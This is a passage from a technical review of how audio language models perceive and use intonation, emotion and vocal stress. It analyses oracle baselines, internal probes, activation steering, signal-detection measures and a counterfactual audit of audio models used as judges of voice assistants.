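Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, 32.2 points, when it also had the transcripts. The models' knowledge of pain and voices is evidently sufficient for the task when the numbers are given as text. All six models that accept text alone did better without the recordings than with them. Li and colleagues suspect that the written values conflict with what the model infers from the sound. The recordings might also trigger the earlier biases, such as choosing the second clip. Replacing the recordings with synthetic readings of the same sentences would help to decide between these explanations, because if the scores stayed low, the speakers'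 own voices couldn't be the cause.

With 20 labelled examples, removing the recordings helped some models and hurt others. The gains from the measurements were also smaller, between 2.9 and 15.2 points, and no model got above 64%. In this task the model has to find a pattern in 160 numbers, whereas in the paired task it only has to tell which of two values is higher.

**The measurements do not help with single recordings.** The experimenters tested four models, the two from OpenAI and the two Qwen models. On neutral sentences, adding the measurements to the recording made no meaningful difference, and with the measurements alone the models performed at chance. This test did not include the Gemini models, which gained so much in pairs.

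A likely reason is that the numbers are raw values. A loudness of 0.84 could come from a quiet person in pain or a loud person at ease, and a single recording gives no way to tell. The classifier that reached 65.7% used values adjusted to each speaker's average. Li and colleagues propose testing adjusted values in the prompt as well. Until somebody does, the chance-level result doesn't show that the models can't reason about pain in a single recording, since this oracle left out information they needed.

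The approach only partly carries over to emotion. On neutrally worded sentences from the LISTEN benchmark, with a neutral recording for reference, the measurements raised Qwen3-Omni from 28.8% to 35.9% and gpt-realtime from 20.8% to 23.9%, but Qwen2.5-Omni fell by about a point.

### Why an oracle score is not a true ceiling

The oracle score may differ from the score the model would reach if it heard perfectly, because the model may not treat a value it hears in the same way as one it reads. Peng and Nuchged caution against assuming that it does, and call their reference a practical upper bound. For example, a model that recognizes anger in a voice but gives voices little weight compared with words will do poorly with the recording and well with the label, and the gap will look like a failure to recognize the anger.

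*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) provides evidence of this preference for words. It reports how accurately six models identified the emotion in a voice when the words were neutral and when they matched the emotion. Matching words raised every model's accuracy, from 49.8% to 100.0% for Qwen2-Audio and from 16.5% to 90.2% for SALMONN. In an experiment where the stated emotion contradicted the voice, the stated emotion was initially about 1,600 times as probable as the vocal one. A score of 100% with a written label may therefore show only how readily a model follows the text.

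Models don't always follow the label or command, either. Peng and Nuchged found that their models sometimes named a different emotion from the one in the text. The shortfall can be much larger in speaking tasks. Kim and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5 explicit commands and had people judge the speech it produced. The listeners recognised the requested accent 74.0% of the time, but the requested emotion only 36.5% of the time.

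A written value can also be clearer than any recording. A speaker may stress a word slightly, or stress two words to different degrees, but a label simply marks a word as stressed or not. The labels in StressTest record what the actor meant to convey, which listeners have to infer from the recording. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 98.1% with the labels, beats human listeners who had only the sound. A model can also see that 0.86 is more than 0.84, even if the difference may be inaudible. Better hearing could not close a gap that comes from information the recording doesn't clearly convey.

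Human performance is a better guide to what can be achieved from a recording, provided people do the task well. Another option is to replace the true labels with labels from a detector that works from the audio. On StressTest, this lowers gpt-4o's target from 86.2% to 83.4%, which is a fairer standard for an audio model because the detector had to identify the stress from the same recordings.

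## Placing the audio score between the two text references

Peng and Nuchged place a model's score on recordings between two scores on text, an arrangement they call a ladder. Their baseline is the transcript-only score (T above), and their reference is the oracle score (O). From these they calculate the net gain from the recording, or shift, and the recovery percentage introduced earlier:

shift = audio − baseline

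recovery = shift / (reference − baseline)

Recovery becomes unstable if the two text scores are close together.

On ESD-English, a collection of emotional speech, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 from the transcript, 0.680 from the recording and 0.991 with the cue. The shift is 0.680 − 0.207 = 0.473, the available range is 0.991 − 0.207 = 0.784, and the recovery is 0.473 / 0.784, or 60%.

The text-only baseline in this example is suspiciously low. ESD-English has every sentence in all four emotions, so a model that gives one valid answer per transcript should be right a quarter of the time. The lower score is probably due to unusable answers, which count as wrong. Raising the baseline to 0.25 only changes Audio Flamingo 3's recovery from 60% to 58%, but it reduces Phi-4-multimodal's from 17% to 2%. Phi-4-multimodal scored 0.128 with text only, 0.266 with audio and 0.963 in the oracle condition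 on the same collection, and much of its apparent gain from audio may come from giving usable answers more often.

### Recordings and prompts

The main results come from three collections. In IViE, 72 speakers of six UK dialects read three pairs of short sentences as statements and questions, giving 430 clips. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same sentences with different emotions. Peng and Nuchged use the happy, sad, angry and neutral recordings, which come to 4,348 clips from CREMA-D and 10,073 from VESUS.

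They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, all with written answers. DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on CREMA-D and ESD-English, so they excluded its results on those two collections. That leaves eleven combinations of model and main collection.

The baseline prompt has the form 'The speaker says: "He is on the lilo"'. The reference prompt adds "(asking a question)" or "(making a statement)" after "says". For emotions, the cues are "(with happiness)", "(with sadness)", "(with anger)" and "(neutrally)". The same question about the speaker follows in both conditions.

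The experimenters wrote out the IViE sentences without punctuation, which would have given away the answer. The emotion transcripts kept their punctuation because the final mark was the same for every emotion. Each clip's result is the majority answer to six prompts for intonation or seven for emotion, which reduces the influence of prompt wording. Half of the intonation prompts put "statement" before "question", and four of the emotion prompts rotate the emotions among the letters A to D.

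### How much the models recovered

| Model | Intonation (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

On intonation, three models gained about a third as much from the recording as from the written cue. DeSTA2.5 gained nothing, because it answered "statement" to every clip. Audio Flamingo 3 did almost as well with the voice as with a written label on CREMA-D, but on VESUS its audio score was less than halfway from the text-only score to the written-label score.

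Recovery doesn't identify the cause of a shortfall. Phi-4 recovered 23% on CREMA-D and Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 24% on VESUS, yet Peng and Nuchged attribute these results to different failures. To tell apart the three internal failures described earlier, they use evidence from inside the models:

| Failure | Evidence | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is not perceived | A probe on the projector's output, which the language model receives, does no better than on a copy with random weights | Phi-4 on both emotion collections |
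| The cue is misinterpreted | The cue reaches the language model, but its late layers do not favour the right category | Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, in part |
| The cue is represented but underused | The late layers favour the right category, but the audio score stays below the reference | All four models on IViE; Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D; Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 on VESUS |

The remaining combination, Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D, comes close enough to the reference that they count no failure.

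### Reading the category from the activations

Peng and Nuchged use the logit lens to find out which category scores higher in the late layers. A language model finally multiplies its last activations by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. For intonation, they compare the scores of tokens such as "question", "asking" and "?" with those of tokens such as "statement" and the full stop.

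They summarise the comparison by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question favours "question" more strongly than a randomly chosen statement does. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. For emotions, they average the AUC of each emotion against the other three. A value of at least 0.75 counts as evidence that the model represents the category, and a value of 0.65 or less as evidence that it doesn't do so cleanly.

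A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because a layer can hold information in a form that the output matrix can't read. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of one text model, while a lens with an additional trained conversion does. Peng and Nuchged rely on peaks in late layers, where this is less of a problem. Still, Qwen2.5-Omni's AUC of 0.63 on VESUS doesn't show that the model identified the wrong emotion. Consistently mistaking one emotion for another would probably give values below 0.5 for at least some emotions, so the emotions seem to be weakly represented rather than misinterpreted.

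The AUC measures only the order of the clips, so the experimenters also estimate how much a simple classifier could learn from the activations. They use a measure from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the activations, Y is the correct label and V is a set of permitted predictors. H_V(Y | ∅) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, when the best permitted predictor is used without the activations, and H_V(Y | X) is the average uncertainty when the activations are available. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message containing the enemy's plans, which is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the information usable.

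In the prosody experiments, V contains only linear classifiers. They can extract at most 1 bit when telling questions from statements and about 2 bits when distinguishing four equally common emotions. A classifier that assigned 80% probability to the right answer on every question-or-statement clip would extract log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits.

These figures cast doubt on some of the verdicts. For Phi-4 on CREMA-D, a probe at the projector was 54% accurate, six points worse than on the copy with random weights, so the verdict was "not perceived". But a linear classifier extracted 0.93 of the 2 bits from a late layer of the language model. Since the words don't indicate the emotion, that information must have come through the projector, so Phi-4 evidently does perceive the emotion, though poorly. The projector probe may have missed the information because it averages the activations over the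 whole clip.

Audio Flamingo 3's lower recovery on VESUS is partly due to the recordings. A probe at the model's projector identified the emotion in 92% of the CREMA-D clips but only 69% of the VESUS clips. The written cue is perfectly clear in both, so the reference is harder to match on VESUS. Harder recordings can't explain the whole shortfall, because a late-layer classifier extracted 1.55 bits on VESUS, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 73% for the correct emotion, while the model's own answers were right only 57% of the time.

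The evidence for underuse is weakest on intonation, because one of the three IViE pairs differs in its words. Speakers read "We live in Ealing" as the statement and "You live in Ealing" as the question. A classifier that recognised only the pronoun would get one bit from a third of the clips, or 0.33 bits on average, and its AUC would be 0.78. The published values for Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3 are 0.23 to 0.41 bits, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83. The pronoun could therefore account for most of the apparent internal evidence of intonation in these models, and would be enough to pass the 0.75 threshold. Repeating the analysis with only the two pairs whose wording is identical would show whether it does. The pronoun alone can't explain the result for DeSTA2.5, because a classifier extracted the full bit from that model's activations.

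Another study supports the broader finding that models can represent a voice without using it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. In Qwen2-Audio, probes identified the style with 78% to 80% accuracy throughout the language model, but the model's descriptions of the speaker's tone matched the style only 19.7% of the time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy fell to 74% by the last layer, yet 53.7% of the descriptions were right. Qwen2.5-Omni thus made much more use of the style, even though its activations revealed slightly less about it. Some of the gap between probe and description accuracy reflects the scoring, which marked Qwen2.5-Omni wrong for describing sad speech as "sleepy".

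### Changing the activations

A readable signal may still have no effect on the answer. Peng and Nuchged therefore changed the activations at the position where the model begins its answer, in the layer where the logit lens worked best. They split the emotions into happy or sad and neutral or angry, so that every test had two classes. For each test, they subtracted the average activations of one class from those of the other and added a multiple of the difference to every clip:

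d = μ₊ − μ₋

h ← h + αd

Here h is the clip's activations, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the two classes, such as "angry" and "neutral", and α sets the strength of the change. In all 18 tests, adding d made the corresponding answer more likely.

The experimenters also used activation patching to replace a clip's activations with those from a matching recording of the opposite class. All 36 replacements shifted the answer probabilities in the expected direction. Patching the first layer of Qwen2.5-Omni or Phi-4 had almost no effect, so the results don't come merely from disturbing the network.

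In the audio models, the edited activations clearly can influence the answer, but this result was not guaranteed. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) describes vision-language models from which a probe could read the result of a comparison between synthetic images, yet strengthening that signal in a single layer did not change the models' answers.

That doesn't mean the edits repaired the models' ability to tell the classes apart. With Qwen2.5-Omni on neutral and angry speech from CREMA-D, the share of angry clips labelled "angry" rose from 36.6% to 75.9% at α = 1 and 100% at α = 2. A model that always answered "angry" would also score 100%. The edit adds the same vector to every clip, so it can't add information about which clips are angry. If the remaining layers were linear, it would raise every clip's log-odds of "angry" by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge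 that some clips from the other class also change label, and describe the effect as a directional bias rather than a selective recovery of the correct class.

Patching has a similar limit, because the experimenter chooses a donor recording whose class is already known. Both methods show that this part of the network can change the answer, but not that the original error arose there.

On intonation, adding d never made DeSTA2.5 answer "question", even at α = 8. Peng and Nuchged attribute this to the model's strong preference for "statement". Each unit of α raised the log-odds of "question" by only 0.29, but patching in the activations from a real question raised them by 7.15. In the other three models, the two methods had effects of similar size on intonation. The vector d may therefore have represented the difference between questions and statements poorly in DeSTA2.5, in which case its failure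 is weak evidence of how hard the answer is to change.

The experimenters also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. Editing 33 to 102 features was enough to push the answers towards the chosen class in 17 of the 18 tests. Even without an edit, replacing Qwen2.5-Omni's activations with the autoencoder's approximate copy seems to have raised its accuracy. The model labelled 46.5% of the questions correctly with the copy, compared with 13.8% at the start of the other experiment. The two tests used different held-out clips, which may explain some of the difference, but such a large jump from an untargeted change is a reason to be cautious about the measure.

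### Better hearing or a different habit?

On IViE, the ladder uses recall on one class. It counts how many questions the model labels as questions, but not how many statements it also labels as questions. A model can therefore raise its score just by labeling more utterances as questions.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to distinguish two classes from the habit of giving one answer. Let H be the share of questions called questions (hits) and F the share of statements called questions (false alarms). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

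d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the model says "question" equally often for both classes. The criterion, c, is positive if the model is reluctant to say "question" and negative if it says so readily. (This d′ has nothing to do with the vector d above.)

| Invented model | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
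|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes the two | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Guesses "question" often | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

If both models had a baseline of 10% and a reference of 100%, both would have a recovery of 56%. When the words are identical, the baseline reflects only the model's habit with written sentences. It doesn't correct for its habit with speech, because a model may say "question" more often when it hears speech than when it reads text.

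Peng and Nuchged chose recall because the failure they want to detect is a missed question. That is a good reason to report it, but the shift is supposed to measure what the audio contributes, and false alarms matter just as much for that. Unless they are reported too, one can't tell how much of the 30% to 36% recovery on intonation comes from hearing the difference. The emotion scores are safer because they average the recall for all four emotions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets only 25%.

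A model's habit of giving one answer can also hide an ability, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) demonstrate in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small text model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. But the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for the valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The model therefore ranked the conclusions well, but its threshold for "YES" was far too low. Raising the threshold increased accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument that the experimenters had not used to set it.

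DeSTA2.5 always answers "statement", which could have the same cause. One could check by fitting a threshold to its final log-odds on some speakers, testing it on others, and counting errors on questions and statements separately. If accuracy rose well above 50%, the model would need recalibration rather than better audio perception.

Recalibration doesn't always close the gap between probes and answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, asked a text model to predict from a written sentence how strongly a reader would emphasise each word. A linear probe was 66.7% accurate, while the model's own answers reached at most 62.0%, and recalibrating them didn't remove the difference. A misplaced threshold also can't explain answers that rank the classes in the wrong order. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*,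 found such answers when language models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The answers often favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts, even though probes could separate the two.

### What the written reference assumes

Peng and Nuchged concede that a model that relies more on words than on voices would also score between the baseline and the reference. Such a model still underuses the voice, so their basic finding stands, but the objection suggests a different cause for the shortfall. The errors could help distinguish the two causes. The sentences in VESUS are neutral in meaning, so a model that relies more on the words should often answer "neutral" when the speaker sounds angry, while one that processes the audio poorly should more often confuse emotions that sound alike.

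The reference can also fall below 100%. On VESUS, it was 98% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 91% for DeSTA2.5. Peng and Nuchged reply that a lower reference rescales the range without changing the order of the three scores, so their conclusion that the models underuse the audio still holds. That is correct, but the rescaling affects comparisons between models. With the same baseline and audio score, a model that is worse at following the written cue gets a higher recovery, which makes it look better at using the voice. If DeSTA2.5's baseline was about 25%, its recovery of 59% implies an audio score of about 64%. With a reference of 100%, the same score would give a recovery of 52%.

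## Finding the failed step item by item

The recovery percentage combines three averages, so it doesn't show whether a model gets the same items wrong in different conditions. Suppose two models must each choose the reply that suits a speaker's tone and also name the speaker's emotion. The table sorts 100 invented items by the results on both tasks.

| Result on the item | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
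| Right emotion, right reply | 70 | 40 |
| Right emotion, wrong reply | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong emotion, right reply | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong emotion, wrong reply | 30 | 0 |

Both models name 70 emotions correctly and choose 70 suitable replies. Suppose they also choose all 100 replies correctly when the emotion is written out, so the two models have the same averages in every condition. Model 1 chooses the wrong reply only when it misidentifies the emotion, so better emotion recognition would probably fix its errors. Model 2 chooses the wrong reply for 30 speakers whose emotion it identified correctly, so better recognition might not help it at all.

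### The counterfactual audit

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* applies this kind of comparison to eleven models used as automatic judges of voice assistants. Each item in its "counterfactual audit" has two recordings of the same words in different tones and two spoken replies, one for each tone. A judge that ignores the voice should choose the same reply for both recordings, and so get one of the two right.

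The single-turn task uses 189 neutrally worded sentences. A speech synthesiser produced each in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies that fit the emotions without naming them.

The multi-turn task has 500 pairs of conversations in which the user's tone changes at different points. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, then for other recommendations, and finishes with "Okay, that's all I need for now." In the first version, the user sounds frazzled as soon as the assistant fails to find any seafood. In the second, the user stays cheerful until the assistant gives a vague answer about whether a guest house's bathrooms are clean. The assistant should apologise for whichever failure changed the user's mood, so the judge has to notice when the tone changed and work out why.

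The experimenters used two formats. In a single judgment, the judge hears one recording and chooses between the replies, as it would in practice. In matching, it hears both recordings and pairs them with the replies. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time in either format.

| Judge | Single-turn, single judgment | Single-turn, matching | Multi-turn, single judgment | Multi-turn, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
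| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Median human | 63.0 | – | 90.0 | – |

These scores come from prompts that told the judge to focus only on the tone or, in the multi-turn task, to look for the point where the tone changes. Without such instructions, no model scored above 55.2% on single judgments in either task.

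### Why matching is easier

The study concludes that a judge with a high matching score has the necessary ability but doesn't use it reliably in single judgments. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. In this invented example, a judge rates how well each reply suits each recording:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 5 | 7 |
| Recording B | 4 | 8 |

The judge likes reply B better whatever the tone, so it chooses B both times and gets one single judgment right. In matching, the correct pairing has a total of 5 + 8 = 13 and the wrong one 7 + 4 = 11, so the judge succeeds. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, state the general condition for images and captions:

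s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

Here sᵢⱼ is the rating of input i with caption or reply j. A constant preference for one reply adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. On Winoground, a test that pairs images with captions, GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75 to 91.38 when Zhu and colleagues scored it by the best overall matching. But the older scoring rule is much stricter, since a random guesser passes it one time in six, compared with one in two for matching.

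Matching also provides more evidence, because the judge can combine two comparisons. If the errors in the two are independent and normally distributed, and the judge favours neither reply, an accuracy of 65.3% on single judgments corresponds to about 71% in matching. Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.0%, and a preference between replies could explain some of the remaining 20 points. Another language model rated the replies for relevance and naturalness, and its scores for the two replies in a typical pair differed by a full point on a five-point scale. The study considers this balanced, but it leaves room for a preference. Counting how often a judge picks the same reply for both recordings would measure this effect.

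Comparing two voices may also be easier for the judge than classifying one. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* discusses a similar difference in hearing tests. A listener needs an internal cut-off to report whether a sound occurred, and the best cut-off depends on the other sounds in the test. But the listener can report which side a sound came from by comparing the sound at the two ears.

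### Three results for each item

To find out why single judgments fail, the experimenters also gave the judges two simpler questions about each item. This produces three results, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- **P (perception):** the judge hears the recording and chooses between two emotions. In the multi-turn task, it must get the emotion right at every user turn.
- **O (oracle):** the judge reads the transcript with the emotion written next to it and chooses between the replies, also in writing.
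- **J (judgment):** the judge hears the recording and chooses between the spoken replies.

There are eight possible combinations.

| P-O-J | The study's name for it |
|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | Reliable integrated judgment |
| 0-1-0 | Perception bottleneck |
| 1-0-0 | Response-mapping bottleneck |
| 1-1-0 | Potemkin or orchestration failure |
| 0-0-0 | Full-stack failure |
| 0-1-1 | Shortcut: perception |
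| 1-0-1 | Shortcut: response-mapping |
| 0-0-1 | Accidental success |

Suppose a user says "They've moved my flight to Thursday" in an angry voice. One reply offers to help with a complaint and the other offers sympathy, which would suit a sad voice better.

**0-1-0.** The judge labels the voice sad and selects sympathy, but it selects the complaint when the transcript is labelled "angry". It can choose the right answer for an angry customer, but it seems not to have recognised the anger in the voice. Better training on voices is the obvious remedy.

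**1-0-0.** The judge recognises the anger but chooses the sympathetic reply even when the anger is stated in text. More training on voices would not fix this. The judge may need to learn which replies suit angry people, or the item may be flawed because sympathy is also a reasonable reply to anger.

**1-1-0.** The judge recognises the anger and can match anger to a suitable reply, but chooses the wrong reply after hearing the recording. The word "Potemkin" comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. A closer parallel is the "compositionality gap", which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples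 where a model gets each of two steps right but their combination wrong.

In 0-1-1, the judge fails the probe by naming the wrong emotion but still chooses the right reply. The words might give the answer away on an ordinary benchmark, but in the audit such shortcuts can't raise a judge's average above 50%. Many of these successes are probably luck, and in others the judge may have picked up something in the voice that it couldn't name.

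### Where the judges failed

On the single-turn task, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both probes but answered wrong (1-1-0) on 26% of all items, Gemini 3 Flash on 25% and Gemini 3 Pro on 19%. Of the items where it passed both probes, Gemini 3 Pro got 26% wrong. DeSTA2.5-Audio got 51% of such items wrong, which is what random answers would give.

The experimenters also had each judge choose a reply based on the transcript and the emotion it had named, even if that emotion was wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent on the single-turn task.

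| Judge | Names the emotion (P) | Reply from the true emotion (O) | Reply from its own label | Reply from the recording (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 | 96.0 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 64.7 | 47.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini have similar J scores, 3.3 points apart, for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini rarely does better than guessing when it names the emotion, and it does about as well from the recording as from its own label. Gemini 3 Flash recognises far more emotions but scores 18.3 points lower from the recording than from its own label. A developer could improve Gemini 3 Flash just by splitting the task into two prompts.

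The multi-turn results are harder to assign to one step. Gemini 3 Pro named the emotion correctly in 88.9% of user turns, but if its errors were independent, it would name all five emotions in a five-turn conversation correctly only 56% of the time. When every emotion was written out, it chose the right reply in 70.3% of conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 52.3%. GPT-4o's near-chance judgments are therefore weak evidence about its hearing, because it couldn't do the task even when it didn't have to listen. No model reached 1-1-1 on more than 31% of the items.

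### Do the results depend on the format or the recordings?

The oracle probe also puts the replies in writing, so a judge could pass O and fail J because it has trouble with audio replies. The experimenters repeated the oracle probe in the audio format with five models. The scores were within three points of the text version when the prompt included an instruction to look for the change of tone, and within five points when it didn't. But the experimenters ran this check only on the multi-turn task, and the high 1-1-0 rates come from the single-turn task.

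Synthetic speech doesn't seem to be the cause. When the experimenters replaced it with recordings of human actors in the single-turn task, the shares of the eight combinations stayed very similar for every model (rank correlations above 0.9). But according to the study's appendix, the main test uses a synthesiser because these actors often failed to convey the emotion clearly. Nobody has yet run the audit on human speech with unmistakable emotions.

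The synthetic recordings may not be clear enough either. On the single-turn task, seven students chose the intended reply between 54% and 72% of the time. One of the study's authors got all 25 of their items right, and the median of the eight listeners was 63%. Gemini 3 Pro, at 65.3%, therefore did about as well as a typical listener. The students only chose replies, so their errors could come from the voices or from the replies. The voices are the more likely cause, because several models chose the intended reply at least 94% of the time when the emotion was written out. If most people can't hear the intended emotion in a recording, a model's wrong answer on it is weak evidence of a defect in the model.

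Human scores can differ just as much from one vocal property to another. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), the best model scored 17.7 points below human listeners on average but 3.8 points above them at judging age, which the listeners found difficult.

The multi-turn comparison is much stronger evidence against the models. Five listeners scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, and no model got above 54.5% on single judgments. The listeners could read a transcript as they listened, but five models that also received the transcript did no better than without it.

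### Lucky guesses

When each question has two options, a judge that guesses every answer passes both probes and fails the judgment on one item in eight. The audit would report a 12.5% rate of Potemkin failures for this judge, which has no abilities, and the failure rate among items where it passed both probes would be 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues double the failure rate on two-option questions so that guessing corresponds to 100%. The audit doesn't double its rates. If it did, Gemini 3 Pro's 26% would be 52%. Doubling makes the scale easier to read, but it doesn't remove the items where the judge passed a probe by luck.

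*Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified* describes the DINA model, a standard way to think about this in educational testing. A student with all the skills an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, and any other student does so with probability g. The "slip" probability s accounts for careless mistakes, and the "guess" probability g accounts for luck.

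We can use this to estimate how many of Gemini 3 Pro's 1-1-0 items are false. We assume that the judge answers correctly whenever it can, that it otherwise guesses between two options, and that all guesses are independent.

1. It passes P on 76.5% of items. If it knows the emotion on a share k and guesses the rest, k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.765, so k = 53%. The other 23.5% are lucky.
2. It passes O on 96.6%, so by the same formula it knows the right reply on 93.2%.
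3. It passes both probes on 0.765 × 0.966 = 73.9% of items, but has both skills on only 0.53 × 0.932 = 49.4%.
4. On the remaining 24.5%, at least one pass was luck. The judge has to guess again in J and is wrong half the time, which produces 12.3% false 1-1-0 items.

| | Predicted without slips | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1-0 items | 12% | 19% |
| Failures among items with two passed probes | 17% | 26% |
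| Accuracy on J | 75% | 65% |

Luck could therefore account for nearly two thirds of the apparent Potemkin failures, but not all. To match the observed figures, the judge would have to choose the wrong reply on 14% to 19% of the items where it really has both skills. The comparison with the judge's own labels also suggests that luck isn't the full explanation. Gemini 3 Pro scored nine points lower from the recording in that test, where guessing doesn't widen the gap because a guessed emotion is again right half the time.

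The independence assumption probably makes the estimate too high. A judge with a vague impression of anger may use that impression both to name the emotion and to choose the reply, in which case its lucky passes don't turn into failures.

Guessing matters most when a model barely beats chance on the perception question. *SAKURA* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) asked older audio models to identify a property of a recording and then to reason from it, for example to name the animal and then one of its physical features. It kept only the items with a correct identification and compared reasoning from audio with reasoning from a written label. On emotion, DeSTA2 scored 51.1% from audio and 94.2% from the label, but lucky guesses can explain the entire gap without any failure to combine the steps. DeSTA2 identified only 34.8% of the emotions, with chance at 25%. By the same reasoning as above,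 about 62% of those identifications were lucky, and a model that reasoned as well from audio as from text would have scored 51%. Luck can't explain the whole gap for Qwen2-Audio, which identified 64.2% of the emotions and should have scored about 66% from audio but scored 45.5%.

If models answer nearly every single-step question correctly, few of those answers can be lucky guesses. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), nine omni-modal models averaged 94.7% on questions about single facts in sound or video. They averaged only 64.1% on questions that combined two facts all nine had identified.

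### Asking more than once

Repeating a probe makes a lucky pass less likely, provided the pass mark is suitable. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave text models eight attempts at each step of a mathematics problem and counted the step as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is reasonable for open-ended answers, which are hard to guess, but a model guessing at random on a two-option question would pass 99.6% of the time. Requiring at least seven correct answers out of eight would cut this to 3.5%.

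Repetition can make a single case convincing. One of the models Wang and colleagues tested solved both steps of a problem in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem eight times even when given both answers. Repetition doesn't fix false failures caused by grading errors, however. The models passed every step but never solved the whole on 33% to 48% of the problems, and a review attributed 22% to 29% of these cases to grading errors, such as a correct answer in a format the software couldn't read.

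The attempts also have to differ, because otherwise a lucky answer would just repeat. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, reran text models with random word choice turned off, and at most 2.7% of the items ever changed between right and wrong. Other setups vary far more. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of scientific simulation, 59% of the items changed between right and wrong over four runs of GPT-5.1.

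Changing the prompt is a better test because P, O and J have to use different prompts, and a change of wording alone can move an item from one combination to another. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) put the answer options of a speech benchmark in all 24 possible orders. Qwen2.5-Omni's average stayed between 62.0% and 63.4%, but the model answered only 40% of the questions correctly in every order.

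The audit already includes every sentence in two tones, so an experimenter could ask the perception question about both recordings, listing the two emotions in each order, and count a pass only if all four answers are right. A judge that always answers "angry" or always picks the first option would fail, and one that guesses independently each time would pass only one time in sixteen.

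## Changing the voice while the words stay the same

The counterfactual audit presents every sentence in two tones, which exposes a judge that ignores the voice. The same approach can show whether a gain from audio comes from the voice at all, and whether an average gain of zero hides helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. Text and oracle conditions leave both questions open.

In a voice-swap test, the experimenter changes the delivery and keeps the words, so a systematic change in the answers must come from the sound. In a conflict test, the words suggest one answer and the voice suggests another, and the model's answer shows which influenced it more.

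Suppose each of 100 sentences has an angry and a happy recording, and the model chooses between those two emotions. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Both right | Same answer twice | Both wrong | Answers that change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the voice | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Uses the voice well | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 90% |
| Uses the voice but often confuses the emotions | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% |

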